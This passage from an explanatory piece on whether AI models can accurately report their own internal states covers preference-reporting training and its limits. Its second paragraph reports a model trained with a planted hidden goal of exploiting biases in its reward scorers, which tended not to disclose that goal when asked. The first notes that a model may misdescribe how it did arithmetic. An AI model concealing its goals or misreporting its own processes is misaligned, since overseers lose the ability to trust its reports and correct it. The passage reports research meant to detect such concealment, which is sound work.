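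But these advantages depend on knowing what the model ought to report. Macbeth's preferences are five numbers combined by a simple sum, and the model has ordinary words for all of them. The parallel calculations behind 36 + 59 have no such familiar description. A model might report Macbeth's preferences accurately and still recite the schoolbook method when asked how it did the addition. Plunkett and colleagues found that practice also helped with preferences they hadn't trained into the model, which is encouraging, but those too were choices between two options that differed in five ways. They say they have not tested entirely different kinds of process.

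Training can also change what a model says about a state without removing the state. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the programs that score its answers. When asked, the model tended not to reveal the goal, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. They knew what to look for because they had planted the goal. Even if a developer trained models to report many planted goals, it might still not know whether they would report one they had picked up by accident.
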